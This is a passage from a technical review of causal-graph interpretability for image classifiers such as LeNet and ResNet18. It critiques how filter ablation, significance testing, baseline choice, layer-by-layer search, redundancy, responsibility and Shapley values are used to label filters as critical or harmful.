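"Noisy" is a loose name for harmful filters, because noise varies from image to image and averages out, while a filter is in this group only if its effect has the same direction often enough to pass the test. A filter that consistently lowers one class's logit may well provide sound evidence for a rival class. For example, a filter might respond to closed loops on the left side of a digit, which are good evidence for an 8 and against a 3. Many handwritten 3s curl enough to activate it slightly. Cutting its connections would raise the logit for 3 on those images, so the filter would count as harmful under the test. But cutting them would also raise the logit for 3 on real 8s, and the network might then misclassify some of them.

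The published graphs for LeNet suggest how much a filter's label depends on the class. In the second layer, filters 0, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 13 and 14 are critical for the digit 3, but only filters 4, 6, 7 and 10 are critical for the digit 8. Filters 0, 8, 13 and 14 must therefore be neutral or harmful for the digit 8, although they are critical for 3.

Calling a filter harmful may also overstate its effect. The published definition of the treatment effect assumes that the network's outputs agree with the true labels. If that means the sample contains only correctly classified images, a harmful filter lowered the winning class's score but did not cause the network to misclassify any of them.

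The label "critical" can also mislead, because softmax ignores any amount added equally to all the logits. A filter that adds 1 to each of LeNet's ten logits would be labelled critical for all ten digits, yet removing it would not change any of the probabilities. Measuring the gap between the class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes avoids this problem. Even then, the choice of measure can determine whether a removal appears to help or hurt. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) reports an example from a classifier that combines convolutional layers with two other kinds. Removing one of its blocks, which are much larger than filters, raised the average probability of the right class but lowered accuracy.

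### Significance is not importance

The t-statistic depends on both the size of an effect and the number of images. Suppose that cutting one filter's connections changes the logit by −0.30 on average over 100 images, with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$, so $t=-3$. If cutting another filter's connections changes the logit by −0.03 on average over 10,000 images, with the same standard deviation, the standard error is 0.01 and again $t=-3$. Both filters count as critical under the test, with p-values of about 0.003, although the first effect is ten times as large as the second. The difference is visible in the 95% confidence intervals, which run from about −0.50 to −0.10 for the first filter and from −0.05 to −0.01 for the second.

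Few filters with a route to the output have an average effect of exactly zero, so nearly all of them would pass the significance test given enough images. The size of a causal graph therefore depends partly on the number of images used. Ahmad and colleagues built the graphs from part of each dataset's validation images and kept the rest for testing. The standard validation set for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, contains 50 images per class, so each graph used fewer than 50 unless they drew on other images as well. They used 100 per class when they timed the procedure. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has about 1,000 test images per digit. If a filter's effects have a standard deviation of 1, the average must reach about 0.41 to be significant with 25 images but only 0.06 with 1,000, so comparing the number of critical filters across datasets means little without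 the sample sizes.

A filter can also fail the test and still have an effect. With an average of −0.15, a standard deviation of 1 and 100 images, $t$ is −1.5 and the filter counts as neutral. But the 90% interval runs from −0.32 to +0.02, so the true effect could be as large as that of the first filter above. Kousar and Zia therefore use an equivalence test. They fix a margin for effects too small to matter, and count an effect as negligible only if its 90% interval lies entirely within that margin. With a margin of 0.1 on either side of zero, the filter with an average of −0.15 is undecided. The one with an average of −0.03 over 10,000 images is negligible, although it counts as critical under the t-test.

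An average near zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel. For example, some people write a 7 with a bar through the stem. Suppose cutting a filter's connections lowers the logit for 7 by 2 on barred 7s and raises it by 2 on plain ones. If the sample has equal numbers of each, the average is zero and the filter counts as neutral for 7, even though cutting its connections changes the logit on every image.

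### Testing hundreds of filters at once

Each convolutional layer in the last stage of ResNet18 has 512 filters. If none of them had any average effect on a class, about 5% would still pass a test at 0.05 by chance. That is 26 filters, about half of them labelled critical and half harmful. (A filter that never responds has an effect of exactly zero on every image and can't pass. The false alarms come from filters whose effects scatter around zero.)

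The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 512 filters the threshold becomes about 0.0001, which requires a $|t|$ of about 3.9 in a large sample, so neither of the filters with $t=-3$ would pass. Holm's procedure is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/512, the next with 0.05/511, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that fails. Corrections can matter even for a few tests. For each of 12 blocks in the smallest of their MambaVision networks, Kousar and Zia compared the damage from removing the block with the damage from an equally large random disturbance. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for five blocks, but only one remained significant after Holm's correction.

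In their supplement, Ahmad and colleagues write that the test takes the mean and variance into account, "controlling thereby for the error type I", or false alarms. But any t-test uses the mean and variance, and that limits the risk of a false alarm for one filter, not for 512. They name no correction for testing many filters, and they don't specify whether 0.05 is the risk for each filter, each layer or the whole graph. If it is for each filter, some filters in the larger graphs are probably there by chance. Those errors can spread, because the filters kept in one layer determine which connections get cut in the layer before it.

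*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, uncorrected for the number of tests, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the photographs' emotional content. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, in which some internal measurements correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at the 0.05 level. Correcting for the number of tests would remove that result, but the paper also recommends a stricter comparison with the same analysis run on a copy of the network with random weights. This would be a useful check on filter graphs, because cutting connections in an untrained network also changes the logits, possibly in the same direction on most images of a class. Many of the untrained network's filters could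 then pass a test against zero, even after correction.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, replace the single yes-or-no test with repeated selection. They delete a random part of the image sample, run a selection method on what is left, and repeat this many times. If the method selects a component in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs, the component is in the circuit. If the method rejects it in more than a fraction $\tau$, it is out. Otherwise they abstain, which gives uncertain filters a category of their own instead of counting them as neutral. The decisions come with a guarantee that they would stay the same after up to

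$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of images, where $p_{\text{del}}$ is the chance of deleting each image. With $\tau=0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}}=0.9$, $r$ is 5. The guarantee covers the choice of images only. A method that reliably selects filters with trivial effects would go on selecting them.

### A cut connection and a silenced map

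In LeNet, setting all of a filter's outgoing weights to zero has the same effect as setting its feature map to zero, because the next layer multiplies the two and the product is zero either way. Setting the filter's own weights to zero is different, because the bias remains and gives every cell of the map the same value, which need not be zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, stress that they removed filters by fixing their responses rather than by changing weights.

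Cutting only some of a filter's connections, as Ahmad and colleagues do, is no longer equivalent to silencing its map. Suppose a filter supports the answer 3 through next-layer filter P and opposes it through next-layer filter Q, and only P is critical. Cutting the connection to P might lower the logit by 2.0. Silencing the whole map also removes the opposition through Q, so it might lower the logit by only 0.1. The filter would be critical by the first method and close to neutral by the second. Both results are correct, because the first method tests one route out of the filter and the second tests the filter as a whole. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly distinguishes path patching, which isolates individual pathways in a language model, from interventions on whole components. Ahmad and colleagues offer both operations as ways to repair a network but don't discuss how their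 results might differ.

Skip connections make the meaning of a cut less clear. In each block of ResNet18, the input $x$ passes through two convolutional layers, which compute $F(x)$, and also travels around them. The block then adds the two:

$$\text{output}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x+F(x)\big).$$

Suppose one channel of $x$ has the value 5 at some position and $F$ adds 1 there, for an output of 6. Cutting the channel's connections into the convolutional layers might reduce $F$'s contribution from 1 to 0.4, but the skip connection still carries the 5 to every later block. In most blocks the skip connection has no weights for $\beta$ to multiply. The treatment effect then reflects only the change in $F$, so a small effect does not show that the channel is unimportant.

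Cutting a filter's connections to the next layer removes its influence completely only if its signal has no other path forward. This holds between the two convolutional layers inside a block, and the ResNet18 filters that Ahmad and colleagues picture come from there, in the network's last block. But they apply their procedure to the whole network, and their definition covers only weights from one layer to the next, with no mention of skip connections. It is therefore unclear what their tests measured where one block meets another.

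### Zero, an average or another image's response

*Circuit Breaking* (2023), a study of language models, defines cutting a connection as computing the receiving component's value as if the source's value were zero. It warns that zero can be a very unusual value and can then act as a strong signal. Part of the measured effect would then come from the zero itself rather than from the loss of the filter's information, as with the impossible combinations of activations that worried Harradon and colleagues. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

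The activation function determines how unusual an output of zero is. The version of LeNet in *Dive into Deep Learning* uses a sigmoid, which turns a sum of zero into 0.5 and gets close to 0 only when the sum is strongly negative, so a map full of zeros is an extreme response. With a ReLU, an ordinary map may contain many zeros.

Most of the evidence against using zero comes from language models. McGrath and colleagues consider zero typically outside the normal range unless layers were randomly switched off during training. These models add every component's output to a shared running total, so *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) argues that a zero from an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones later. In its experiments, setting removed components' outputs to zero meant keeping more components to preserve performance.

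For convolutional networks, Morcos and colleagues found the opposite. They removed growing numbers of feature maps from networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting each map either to zero or to its average at each position over the training images. The averages did more damage, possibly because an average map is unlike any real one, so they used zero in their other experiments. An edge filter, for example, responds in different places on different images, so its average is a faint blur across the whole map. Zero is also an ordinary output for the ReLUs in their networks.

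The two replacements remove different things. We can write a filter's map as

$$m_j=\bar m_j+(m_j-\bar m_j),$$

where $\bar m_j$ is the average map. Setting the map to zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the average removes only the second. The average part acts like an extra bias in the next layer, and training adjusted the other biases with it present. A filter that responds identically to every image therefore carries no information about any of them, but it can still look critical when an experimenter cuts its connections. A path intervention can't separate the two parts, because $\beta$ scales both.

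The choice of images used to compute a filter's average response matters greatly for a graph of a single class. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing a response with an average deletes only the information that varies across the chosen images. Suppose a filter's response is about 4.0 on every 3 and 0.5 on every other digit. Replacing its response to a 3 with the average over 3s changes almost nothing, so the filter looks neutral for the class it identifies best. The average over equal numbers of all ten digits is 0.85, and replacing the response with that value would reveal the filter's contribution.

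Resampling replaces the map with the same filter's response to another image, chosen at random. Because each replacement is a real response, McGrath and colleagues consider resampling probably the most principled option, though the replacement and the other filters' maps may still form an impossible combination. They also note that resampling averages the effects of many replacements, while mean ablation measures the effect of one average replacement. Suppose a filter's response is 0 on half the images and 4 on the other half, and the next filter subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU. Replacing the response with its average, 2, gives an output of 0. Resampling gives 0 half the time and 2 the other half, or 1 on average. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) considers replacing the map with a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible.

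The choice between resampling and averages may affect the size of the effects more than their order. In the smallest MambaVision network, Kousar and Zia found that the two methods ranked the 12 blocks almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.96), but resampling did significantly more damage in seven of them. They had expected more damage from resampling because the difference between two random responses is about $\sqrt2$ times as large as the difference between one response and the average. Switching methods might therefore change how filters are sorted by a fixed threshold, even if their ranking stays the same.

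Their comparison with random disturbances raises a harder problem, which is that ablation may do damage by disturbing the next layer and not by removing information. They took the change that mean ablation makes to a block's output and shuffled it among the channels, which kept its size but destroyed its relation to what the block had computed. In the same network, the shuffled changes did almost the same damage as the real ones. The average difference in accuracy was −0.016 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. In DeiT-Small, a classifier without convolutional layers of the usual kind, real removal lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did, so the method can detect lost information. These tests removed blocks, not filters, and removing a MambaVision block lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average. But the same control would work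 for filters. An experimenter could cut a filter's connections, separately disturb the next layer by an equally large random amount, and call the filter critical only if the cut lowered the logit more.

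## Building the graph from the class back to the image

The experimenter must decide which of the filters' connections to cut before a significance test can sort the filters. Ahmad and colleagues decide by working backwards from the class. They find the critical units in the last hidden layer, then the units in the previous layer that act on them, and so on back to the first convolutional layer. This takes seconds for a small network. But the result in each layer depends on the choices made in layers closer to the output, so a mistake there can make the method miss parts of the network nearer the image.

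### One layer at a time

The search starts with a target set $T_L=\{k\}$, which contains only the output for class $k$. For each earlier layer $l$, the critical units are

$$T_l=\{\,j:\ \overline{TE}_j<0\ \text{ and }\ p_j<0.05\,\},$$

where the average effect $\overline{TE}_j$ and its p-value $p_j$ come from cutting all of unit $j$'s connections to $T_{l+1}$ at once. The units in $T_l$ then become the targets for the layer before.

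In LeNet, with the layer sizes given earlier, the search for the digit 3 takes four rounds:

1. The last hidden layer, fc2, has 84 units, and each has one connection to the output for 3. The experimenter cuts one of these connections, runs the sample images of 3s, records the changes in the logit, restores the connection and moves on to the next unit. Thirteen units are critical.
2. The layer before it, fc1, has 120 units with 84 outgoing connections each. For each unit, the experimenter cuts the 13 connections to critical fc2 units together and leaves the other 71 alone. Eight units are critical.
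3. The second convolutional layer, conv2, has 16 filters. After pooling, each filter's map has 25 numbers, and each number has its own weight to every fc1 unit. Cutting a filter's connections to the eight critical fc1 units removes 200 of its 3,000 outgoing weights. Eight filters are critical.
4. The first convolutional layer, conv1, has six filters. Cutting a filter's connections to the eight critical conv2 filters removes 200 of its 400 outgoing weights. Three filters are critical, and the search ends because only the image comes before them.

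The first round doesn't need an intervention. The logit for 3 is a weighted sum of the fc2 responses plus a bias, so cutting the connection from unit $j$ changes the logit by exactly $-w_{3j}\,a_j(x)$, where $w_{3j}$ is the weight and $a_j(x)$ the unit's response. One can calculate this from the weights and the intact network's recorded responses. If the units use ReLUs, their responses are never negative, so the sign of the weight determines whether a unit can be critical or harmful. The test is then easy to pass. With 100 images, a unit with a positive weight is critical even if it responds to only four of them, provided those responses are equally strong. Thirteen critical units out of 84 is few by that standard, unless many units rarely respond to a 3.

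Ahmad and colleagues store the results in two dictionaries. One, $\mathcal G$, is the causal explanatory graph, which holds the critical units and their connections. The other, $\mathcal D$, holds the harmful units, which never become targets. In the preprint, however, they described $\mathcal D$ as a dictionary of irrelevant nodes, and the drawings in their supplement group "irrelevant and noisy" units together, so $\mathcal D$ may also contain neutral units. This matters to anyone who wants to improve a classifier by switching off the units in $\mathcal D$, because switching off a neutral unit should make little difference.

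The arrows in the graph have weaker support than the units. In every round after the first, the experimenter cuts a unit's connections to all the targets together, so the test shows only that the connections matter as a group. Suppose that cutting a conv1 filter's connections to eight targets lowers the logit by 1.9. The graph would show eight arrows even if one connection accounted for a fall of 2.0 and the other seven together accounted for a rise of 0.1.

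### The graphs for 3 and 8

The supplement from Ahmad and colleagues lists the critical units for two digits. The last column below gives the average number of units that two random selections of the same sizes would share. For example, random selections of 8 and 12 units from 120 would share 0.8 units on average (8 × 12/120).

| Layer | Critical for 3 | Critical for 8 | Shared | Shared by chance |
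|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 (6 filters) | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 2, 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| conv2 (16 filters) | 0, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 13, 14 | 4, 6, 7, 10 | 4 | 2.0 |
| fc1 (120 units) | 0, 8, 34, 52, 69, 70, 81, 83 | 25, 28, 34, 39, 49, 51, 54, 63, 69, 83, 100, 104 | 3 | 0.8 |
| fc2 (84 units) | 9, 27, 28, 31, 32, 34, 47, 68, 70, 71, 76, 80, 81 | 3, 23, 31, 37, 41, 45, 47, 49, 51, 67, 70, 71, 74, 80 | 5 | 2.2 |

The two graphs use the same conv1 filters, and all four conv2 filters in the graph for 8 are also in the graph for 3. In the fully connected layers, they share only units 34, 69 and 83 in fc1, and units 31, 47, 70, 71 and 80 in fc2. Of the filters and units that appear in at least one of the graphs, the two share 100% in conv1, 50% in conv2, 18% in fc1 and 23% in fc2.

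It is tempting to conclude that the early layers detect strokes common to many digits and that the later layers combine them in ways particular to each one. That may well be true, but these graphs are poor evidence for it. They keep half of conv1 and only 7 to 10% of fc1, so even random selections would overlap much more in conv1. Compared with chance, the overlap is twice as large as expected in both convolutional layers, 2.3 times in fc2 and nearly four times in fc1. By that measure the later layers share at least as much as the early ones. (The chance figures assume that every unit was available for selection. If half of the fc1 units never respond to either digit, random selections from the rest would share 1.6 units instead of 0.8.)

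A shared filter may also affect the two digits in different ways. Conv2 filter 4 is in both graphs, but the experimenter tested it through eight fc1 units for the digit 3 and twelve for the digit 8, with only three units in common. The graph for the 8 has half as many conv2 filters as the graph for the 3, which is a little surprising because an 8 looks like a 3 with the left side closed and might be expected to need extra filters. The indices alone can't explain the difference.

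Ahmad and colleagues' graphs cover only one of the 45 possible pairs of digits, and both come from a single trained network. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, compared all ten digits in a LeNet, using a different method of finding paths. On average, the paths for two digits shared about half of their combined connections. The figure was about 0.35 for pairs that included the digit 1, which has a distinctive shape, and 0.6 for 5 and 8, the most similar pair. The corresponding figure for Ahmad and colleagues' graphs, counting units in all four layers, is 15 out of 50, or 0.30. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Qiu and colleagues merged the paths of every correctly classified training image of a digit. A connection therefore counted even if it mattered for only one image, which tends to increase the overlap.

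A larger network provides better evidence that later layers are more specialised. In *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (2018), Wang, Su and colleagues estimated how much each channel of VGG16, a 16-layer classifier, mattered to the prediction for each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. When they grouped the photographs by these estimates, one layer at a time, the groups matched the true classes more closely in later layers. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes the critical paths of different classes as "almost exclusive" of each other. That is much stronger than anything in the LeNet results, but the paper selects critical neurons in the higher layers, where one would expect the least sharing.

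Starting from a class also makes shared features harder to find, because each search covers one class and someone has to compare the graphs afterwards. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) raises this objection to methods that start from class logits. Its own method found a radiating pattern in ResNet50 shared by daisies and peacocks, and a wheel pattern shared by tanks, minibuses and moving vans.

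### The cost of one graph

Ahmad and colleagues timed the search on 100 images of one class, using a workstation with a 16-core processor and an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card.

| Network | Images | Time for one class |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 23 s |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 27 s |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 32 min 13 s |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 34 min 37 s |
| Tiny ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 19 min 3 s |
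| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 44 min 6 s |
| ResNet50V2 | ImageNet | 2 h 54 min 1 s |

Building LeNet's graphs for all ten digits would take about four minutes. On the same machine, building graphs for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 24 days for ResNet18 and four months for ResNet50V2, so in practice a user would choose a few classes.

The time depends mainly on the number of units to test. LeNet has 226 units below the output, so 100 images require 22,600 altered runs. ResNet18 has 3,904 filters in its main convolutional layers, so its 35 minutes amount to about half a second per filter. Oddly, the tiny ConvNeXt finished in about half the time of ResNet18, although it is a larger network.

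Ahmad and colleagues justify selecting targets on the grounds that it reduces computation, since manipulating every possible connection would be intractable in a large network. For the digit 3 in LeNet, their method takes 226 cuts per image, while cutting connections one at a time would take 12,180. But cutting all of a unit's outgoing connections at once also takes 226, so the saving comes from cutting connections in groups, not from restricting the groups to critical targets. The restriction does change the meaning of the result, as in the earlier example with filters P and Q.

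For MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and the tiny ConvNeXt, Ahmad and colleagues also skipped the 10% of weights in each layer whose norms were closest to the layer's average, reasoning that these weights are probably similar to each other and don't all need testing. Similar norms are weak evidence of similar function. A filter for horizontal edges and the same filter turned by 90 degrees have identical norms but respond to different things. An average norm also doesn't suggest that a filter is unimportant. If time is proportional to the number of tests, skipping these weights saved only about 20 minutes or less of a full search on ResNet50V2 that would have taken about 3 hours and 13 minutes. They don't explain how the graph treats the skipped filters.

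### What a dropped unit hides

If the search wrongly drops a unit in a late layer, it never cuts the connections leading into it. Earlier units that affect the class through that unit can then look neutral, however much they contribute.

Suppose that 20 fc2 units each add 0.15 to the logit for 3 on average, but each effect varies too much to be significant. All 20 count as neutral, although together they add 3.0. Suppose also that only one fc1 unit activates them, and that it doesn't influence the 13 critical units. Silencing this fc1 unit would lower the logit by 3.0, but the search cuts only its connections to critical units, so it measures an effect of zero and drops the unit too. It may then drop any conv2 filter that works mainly through that unit.

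These losses accumulate with depth, as do false alarms. If the search has a 90% chance of keeping each unit that belongs in the graph, and the chances are independent, it keeps every unit on a given four-layer route 66% of the time. For a route through 17 convolutional layers, the depth of ResNet18, this falls to 17%. These percentages overstate the damage to the whole graph, because most filters have many routes to the output and the search needs to find only some of them.

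More images would reduce the number of units dropped by chance, but the search could still miss units that help a class by keeping other units at zero. Suppose an fc2 unit has a weight of −2 to the logit for 3. On images of a 3, one fc1 unit contributes −2.0 to the fc2 unit's input and the rest contribute a total of 1.5, so the sum is −0.5 and a ReLU turns it into zero. Without that fc1 unit, the fc2 unit's response would be 1.5 and the logit would fall by 3.0. But because the fc2 unit is already at zero on these images, cutting its connection to the logit changes nothing. The search therefore treats the fc2 unit as neutral, doesn't make it a target, and never cuts the fc1 connection that keeps it at zero.

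A unit can also have strong effects that cancel. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) examined a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units and no convolutional layers. One unit in the first hidden layer responded to images of 3s but contributed almost nothing to the logit for 3, because the positive and negative contributions along its 16,384 routes to that logit nearly cancelled. In other cases, contributions of similar total size left a large net effect, positive for the digit 9 and negative for the digit 8. Liu and colleagues calculated these contributions from gradients, so a cut might give somewhat different values, but the problem for a method that tests units is the same. Restricting the cuts to critical targets exposes some of this cancellation because the routes through harmful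 units stay intact, but it does not help if the opposing routes all lead through critical units.

Liu and colleagues also search for strong routes without committing to a choice at each layer. They define a route's contribution so that the contributions of all routes add up exactly to the difference between the output for the image and the output for a baseline, such as a blank image. Their algorithm builds routes step by step and calculates an upper limit on the strength of any complete route that begins with a given partial route. It always extends the partial route with the highest limit, and accepts a complete route only when its contribution exceeds every remaining limit. A weak-looking first step therefore can't eliminate a strong route. On a laptop, the algorithm handled a 12-layer network with about $10^{28}$ routes. However, it is not guaranteed to always be fast, and listing strong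 routes doesn't test what happens when someone cuts them.

A simpler way to check Ahmad and colleagues' method would be to silence each neutral unit completely after the search. A large effect would mean a route was missing from the graph. In LeNet, this check would at most double the number of runs.

### Earlier searches for critical paths

In 2019, Qiu and colleagues had already searched backwards from the predicted class. For each neuron on the path, starting with the output, they multiplied every input by its weight and kept the smallest set of products that added up to at least half of the neuron's value. They then did the same for each input they had kept. In the last layer, these products equal the effects that Ahmad and colleagues measure by cutting connections, apart from the sign. In earlier layers, Qiu and colleagues rank contributions to the next neuron, whether or not that neuron's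 response to this particular input matters much for the class, while Ahmad and colleagues measure every effect at the logit. But adding up the largest products avoids the problem of sample size, because a contribution has to be large to be included.

Wang and colleagues did not search layer by layer at all. They gave each channel a gate, a number $\lambda$ that multiplies its output, and adjusted all the gates together for one image to minimise

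$$L\big(f(x),\,f(x;\lambda)\big)+0.05\sum_i|\lambda_i|,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0.$$

The first term penalises changes in the network's output probabilities, and the second pushes gates towards zero. After 30 steps, the channels with gates above zero formed the critical data routing path. On average, it contained 13.5% of VGG16's channels and gave the same top answer as the full network. Since the search in one layer doesn't depend on the result from another, an error in a late layer doesn't automatically exclude earlier layers. Each path describes a single image, so a description of a class has to combine many paths. Searches that start with the whole network and prune it remain common. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) uses one to find class circuits in vision transformers from 128 images per class.

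In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) showed that pruning some neurons changes the inputs to others, so a neuron that was silent on the image can become active. The pruned network may then give the right answer by a route that the original network never used. To show how far this can go, they wrote a pruning algorithm that deliberately spared silent neurons. Among the 10% of VGG16's neurons that it kept, about 69% had originally been silent. The figure for Wang and colleagues' method was about 8% when every gate started at 1, and higher with random starting values.

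Khakzar and colleagues proposed selecting neurons by their contributions in the intact network. One version estimates the effect of removing a neuron as its response multiplied by the gradient of the output, which requires only one run of the network for all neurons. A neuron whose response is zero scores zero. They ranked the neurons of all layers in a single list, so a neuron's place did not depend on which later neurons had already been selected. The estimate is approximate. For filter A in the earlier worked example, it would be a fall of 3.4 in the logit, but the actual fall is 3.0 because the ReLU stops at zero.

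Ahmad and colleagues get the exact figure by cutting connections. They also avoid the problem with silent neurons, because they restore each connection before cutting the next. But they never remove the rejected units together, so their search does not test whether the remaining units are sufficient.

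## When filters stand in for one another

Suppose that filters A and B both respond to the curve at the top of a 3, and that the network's score for 3 is the larger of their two responses. On a clear 3, both responses are 4, so the score is 4. Silencing either filter leaves the score at 4 because the other still responds. Each filter therefore has a treatment effect of zero, so the significance test labels both neutral and the causal graph omits them. Silencing both at once lowers the score to 0, but the search that Ahmad and colleagues use never silences them together.

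Removing filters one at a time fails when a second copy of the same evidence doesn't change the later layers' output. This happens when the score is the larger of two equal activations, A and B, which a network can easily compute as $B+\mathrm{ReLU}(A-B)$. Duplication alone doesn't cause the failure, because if A and B were both 4 and the score were A + B, silencing either filter would lower it from 8 to 4, and both would be critical.

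Silencing one filter at a time can also understate the effect of a filter that passes the test. If A's response is 5 and B's is 4, silencing A lowers the score by 1 and silencing B does nothing. The graph would include A with a small effect and omit B, although the pair accounts for the whole score of 5.

The clearest evidence that this happens in practice comes from language models. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trained language models to concentrate a behaviour in a small part of their connections, called a circuit, and then removed those connections one at a time and all together. In the largest circuit for completing Python documentation, no single removal lowered accuracy by as much as 5 percentage points. Removing the whole circuit for that task lowered median accuracy from 100% to 0%, while removing the same number of random connections left it at about 97%.

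Training can encourage redundancy among filters too. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) trained a classifier of face photographs while randomly switching off each filter with a probability of one half. They could then remove almost half of its filters, starting with the least valuable, without much harm. But removing the 30 most valuable filters still ruined the classifier, so the filters were far from interchangeable.

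### Responsibility

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation covers cases in which one cause backs up another. Roughly, A is a cause if the outcome depends on A as things stand, or would depend on A under some contingency, meaning a change to other variables that leaves the outcome the same.

Let the outcome be that the network answers 3, and suppose that it does so whenever the score is above 2. With B silenced, the score is still 4 and the answer is still 3, but silencing A would now change the answer. A is therefore a cause, and by the same argument so is B. The usual measure of a cause's responsibility is

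$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that someone must change before the outcome depends on this one. A filter whose removal changes the answer by itself has $k=0$ and a responsibility of 1. A and B each have $k=1$ and a responsibility of 1/2. If any two of five equally strong filters were enough for the answer, an experimenter would have to silence three others before a given filter mattered, so each would have a responsibility of 1/4.

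Debbi (2021), in *Causal Explanation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied this idea to filters in a method called CexCNN. The method weights filters by responsibility and by blame. In the theory, blame is the average responsibility over the situations that might hold. CexCNN projects the weights onto the image to show which features contributed most to the network's decision. Debbi also proposed using the weights to compress a network by pruning its less important filters.

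Redundancy makes that second use risky. If ten filters could each support an answer alone, each would have a responsibility of 1/10. Someone who pruned every filter below 0.2 would remove all ten, and the network could no longer recognize the class. The scores are valid only for the network in which they were computed. After nine of the ten filters are removed, the last one has a responsibility of 1, so a careful pruner would have to recalculate the scores after every removal.

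In *SUNY*, Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023) object that responsibility counts causes and ignores how much the output changes. Responsibility also depends on the threshold chosen for the outcome. With responses of 5 and 4, A and B each have a responsibility of 1/2 if the answer requires a score above 2. If it requires a score above 4.5, A has a responsibility of 1 and B has none, because B alone cannot reach that score.

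Finding $k$ requires searching over groups of filters. A layer of 512 filters has 130,816 pairs and about 22 million groups of three, so an exact calculation soon becomes impractical unless $k$ is very small.

### Sharing the credit

Ghorbani and Zou measure each filter's contribution as the rise in the score when it is switched on, averaged over all the orders in which the filters could be switched on. Whichever of A and B is switched on first gets a credit of 4 and the other gets 0, so each averages 2. With responses of 5 and 4, A gets 5 if it is first and 1 if it is second, for an average of 3, while B gets 4 or 0, for an average of 2. The credits always add up to the full score.

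This average is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. For filter $i$ in a network with a set $N$ of filters, it is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}},$$

where $V(S)$ is the network's performance with only the filters in $S$ working. Ghorbani and Zou disable the other filters by fixing their outputs at the average over a set of images. They justify the formula by three requirements. A filter that never changes the performance of any set gets zero, two filters that are interchangeable in every set get equal credit, and if performance is the sum of two measures, each filter's credit is the sum of its credits for the two. The formula is the only way of dividing the total that meets all three.

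The average hides the relation between the filters, however. Suppose again that both responses are 4 and that the answer requires a score above 2. Three different rules give A the same Shapley value:

| Score for 3 | Effect of silencing A alone | Responsibility of A | Shapley value of A | Smallest set that keeps the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| larger of A and B | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | A or B |
| average of A and B | −2 | 1 | 2 | A and B |
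| smaller of A and B | −4 | 1 | 2 | A and B |

The filters are substitutes under the first rule, but under the last rule neither is useful without the other. Knowing only that A has a Shapley value of 2 isn't enough to tell whether A is safe to remove.

Calculating the values exactly is infeasible for a large network. Ghorbani and Zou estimated them for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters before its final layer, by removing filters in random orders. To reduce computation, they stopped going through an order once accuracy had fallen below a threshold and gave the remaining filters in that order no credit. They also stopped sampling filters that were clearly inside or outside the top 100.

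Even so, the calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. They put the total at about 45 million forward passes, but they also report using 3,000 removal orders, most of which ended before 1,500 removals. That suggests closer to 4.5 million evaluations, each on 128 images. Testing every filter once would take 17,216 evaluations.

The early stops also lower the scores of redundant filters relative to filters with no stand-in. Removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random is enough to break it, so a filter can get credit only if it is among the first tenth removed. A filter with no stand-in meets that condition in 10% of orders. A gets credit only if B is removed before it and both are in the first tenth, which happens in only 0.5% of orders. By this rough calculation, a filter with no stand-in would score 20 times as high as A for the same loss of performance,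 compared with twice as high in a network of two filters. A would still get some credit but might fall well outside the top 100.

Removing the 10 top-ranked filters lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters for individual classes, after excluding the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For the four classes they show (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing filters in order of their Shapley values damaged recognition more than removing them in order of their individual effects.

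That comparison seems to favour accounting for interactions, but the choice of measure may explain part of the result. For each class, they calculated the values from 25 images and measured performance as the share of those images the network recognised. Removing one filter can change that share only in steps of 4 percentage points, and most removals probably don't change it at all. Thousands of filters would then tie at zero when tested individually. Measuring the drop in the logit, as Ahmad and colleagues do, would break those ties without averaging over sets.

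### Separate scores for necessity and sufficiency

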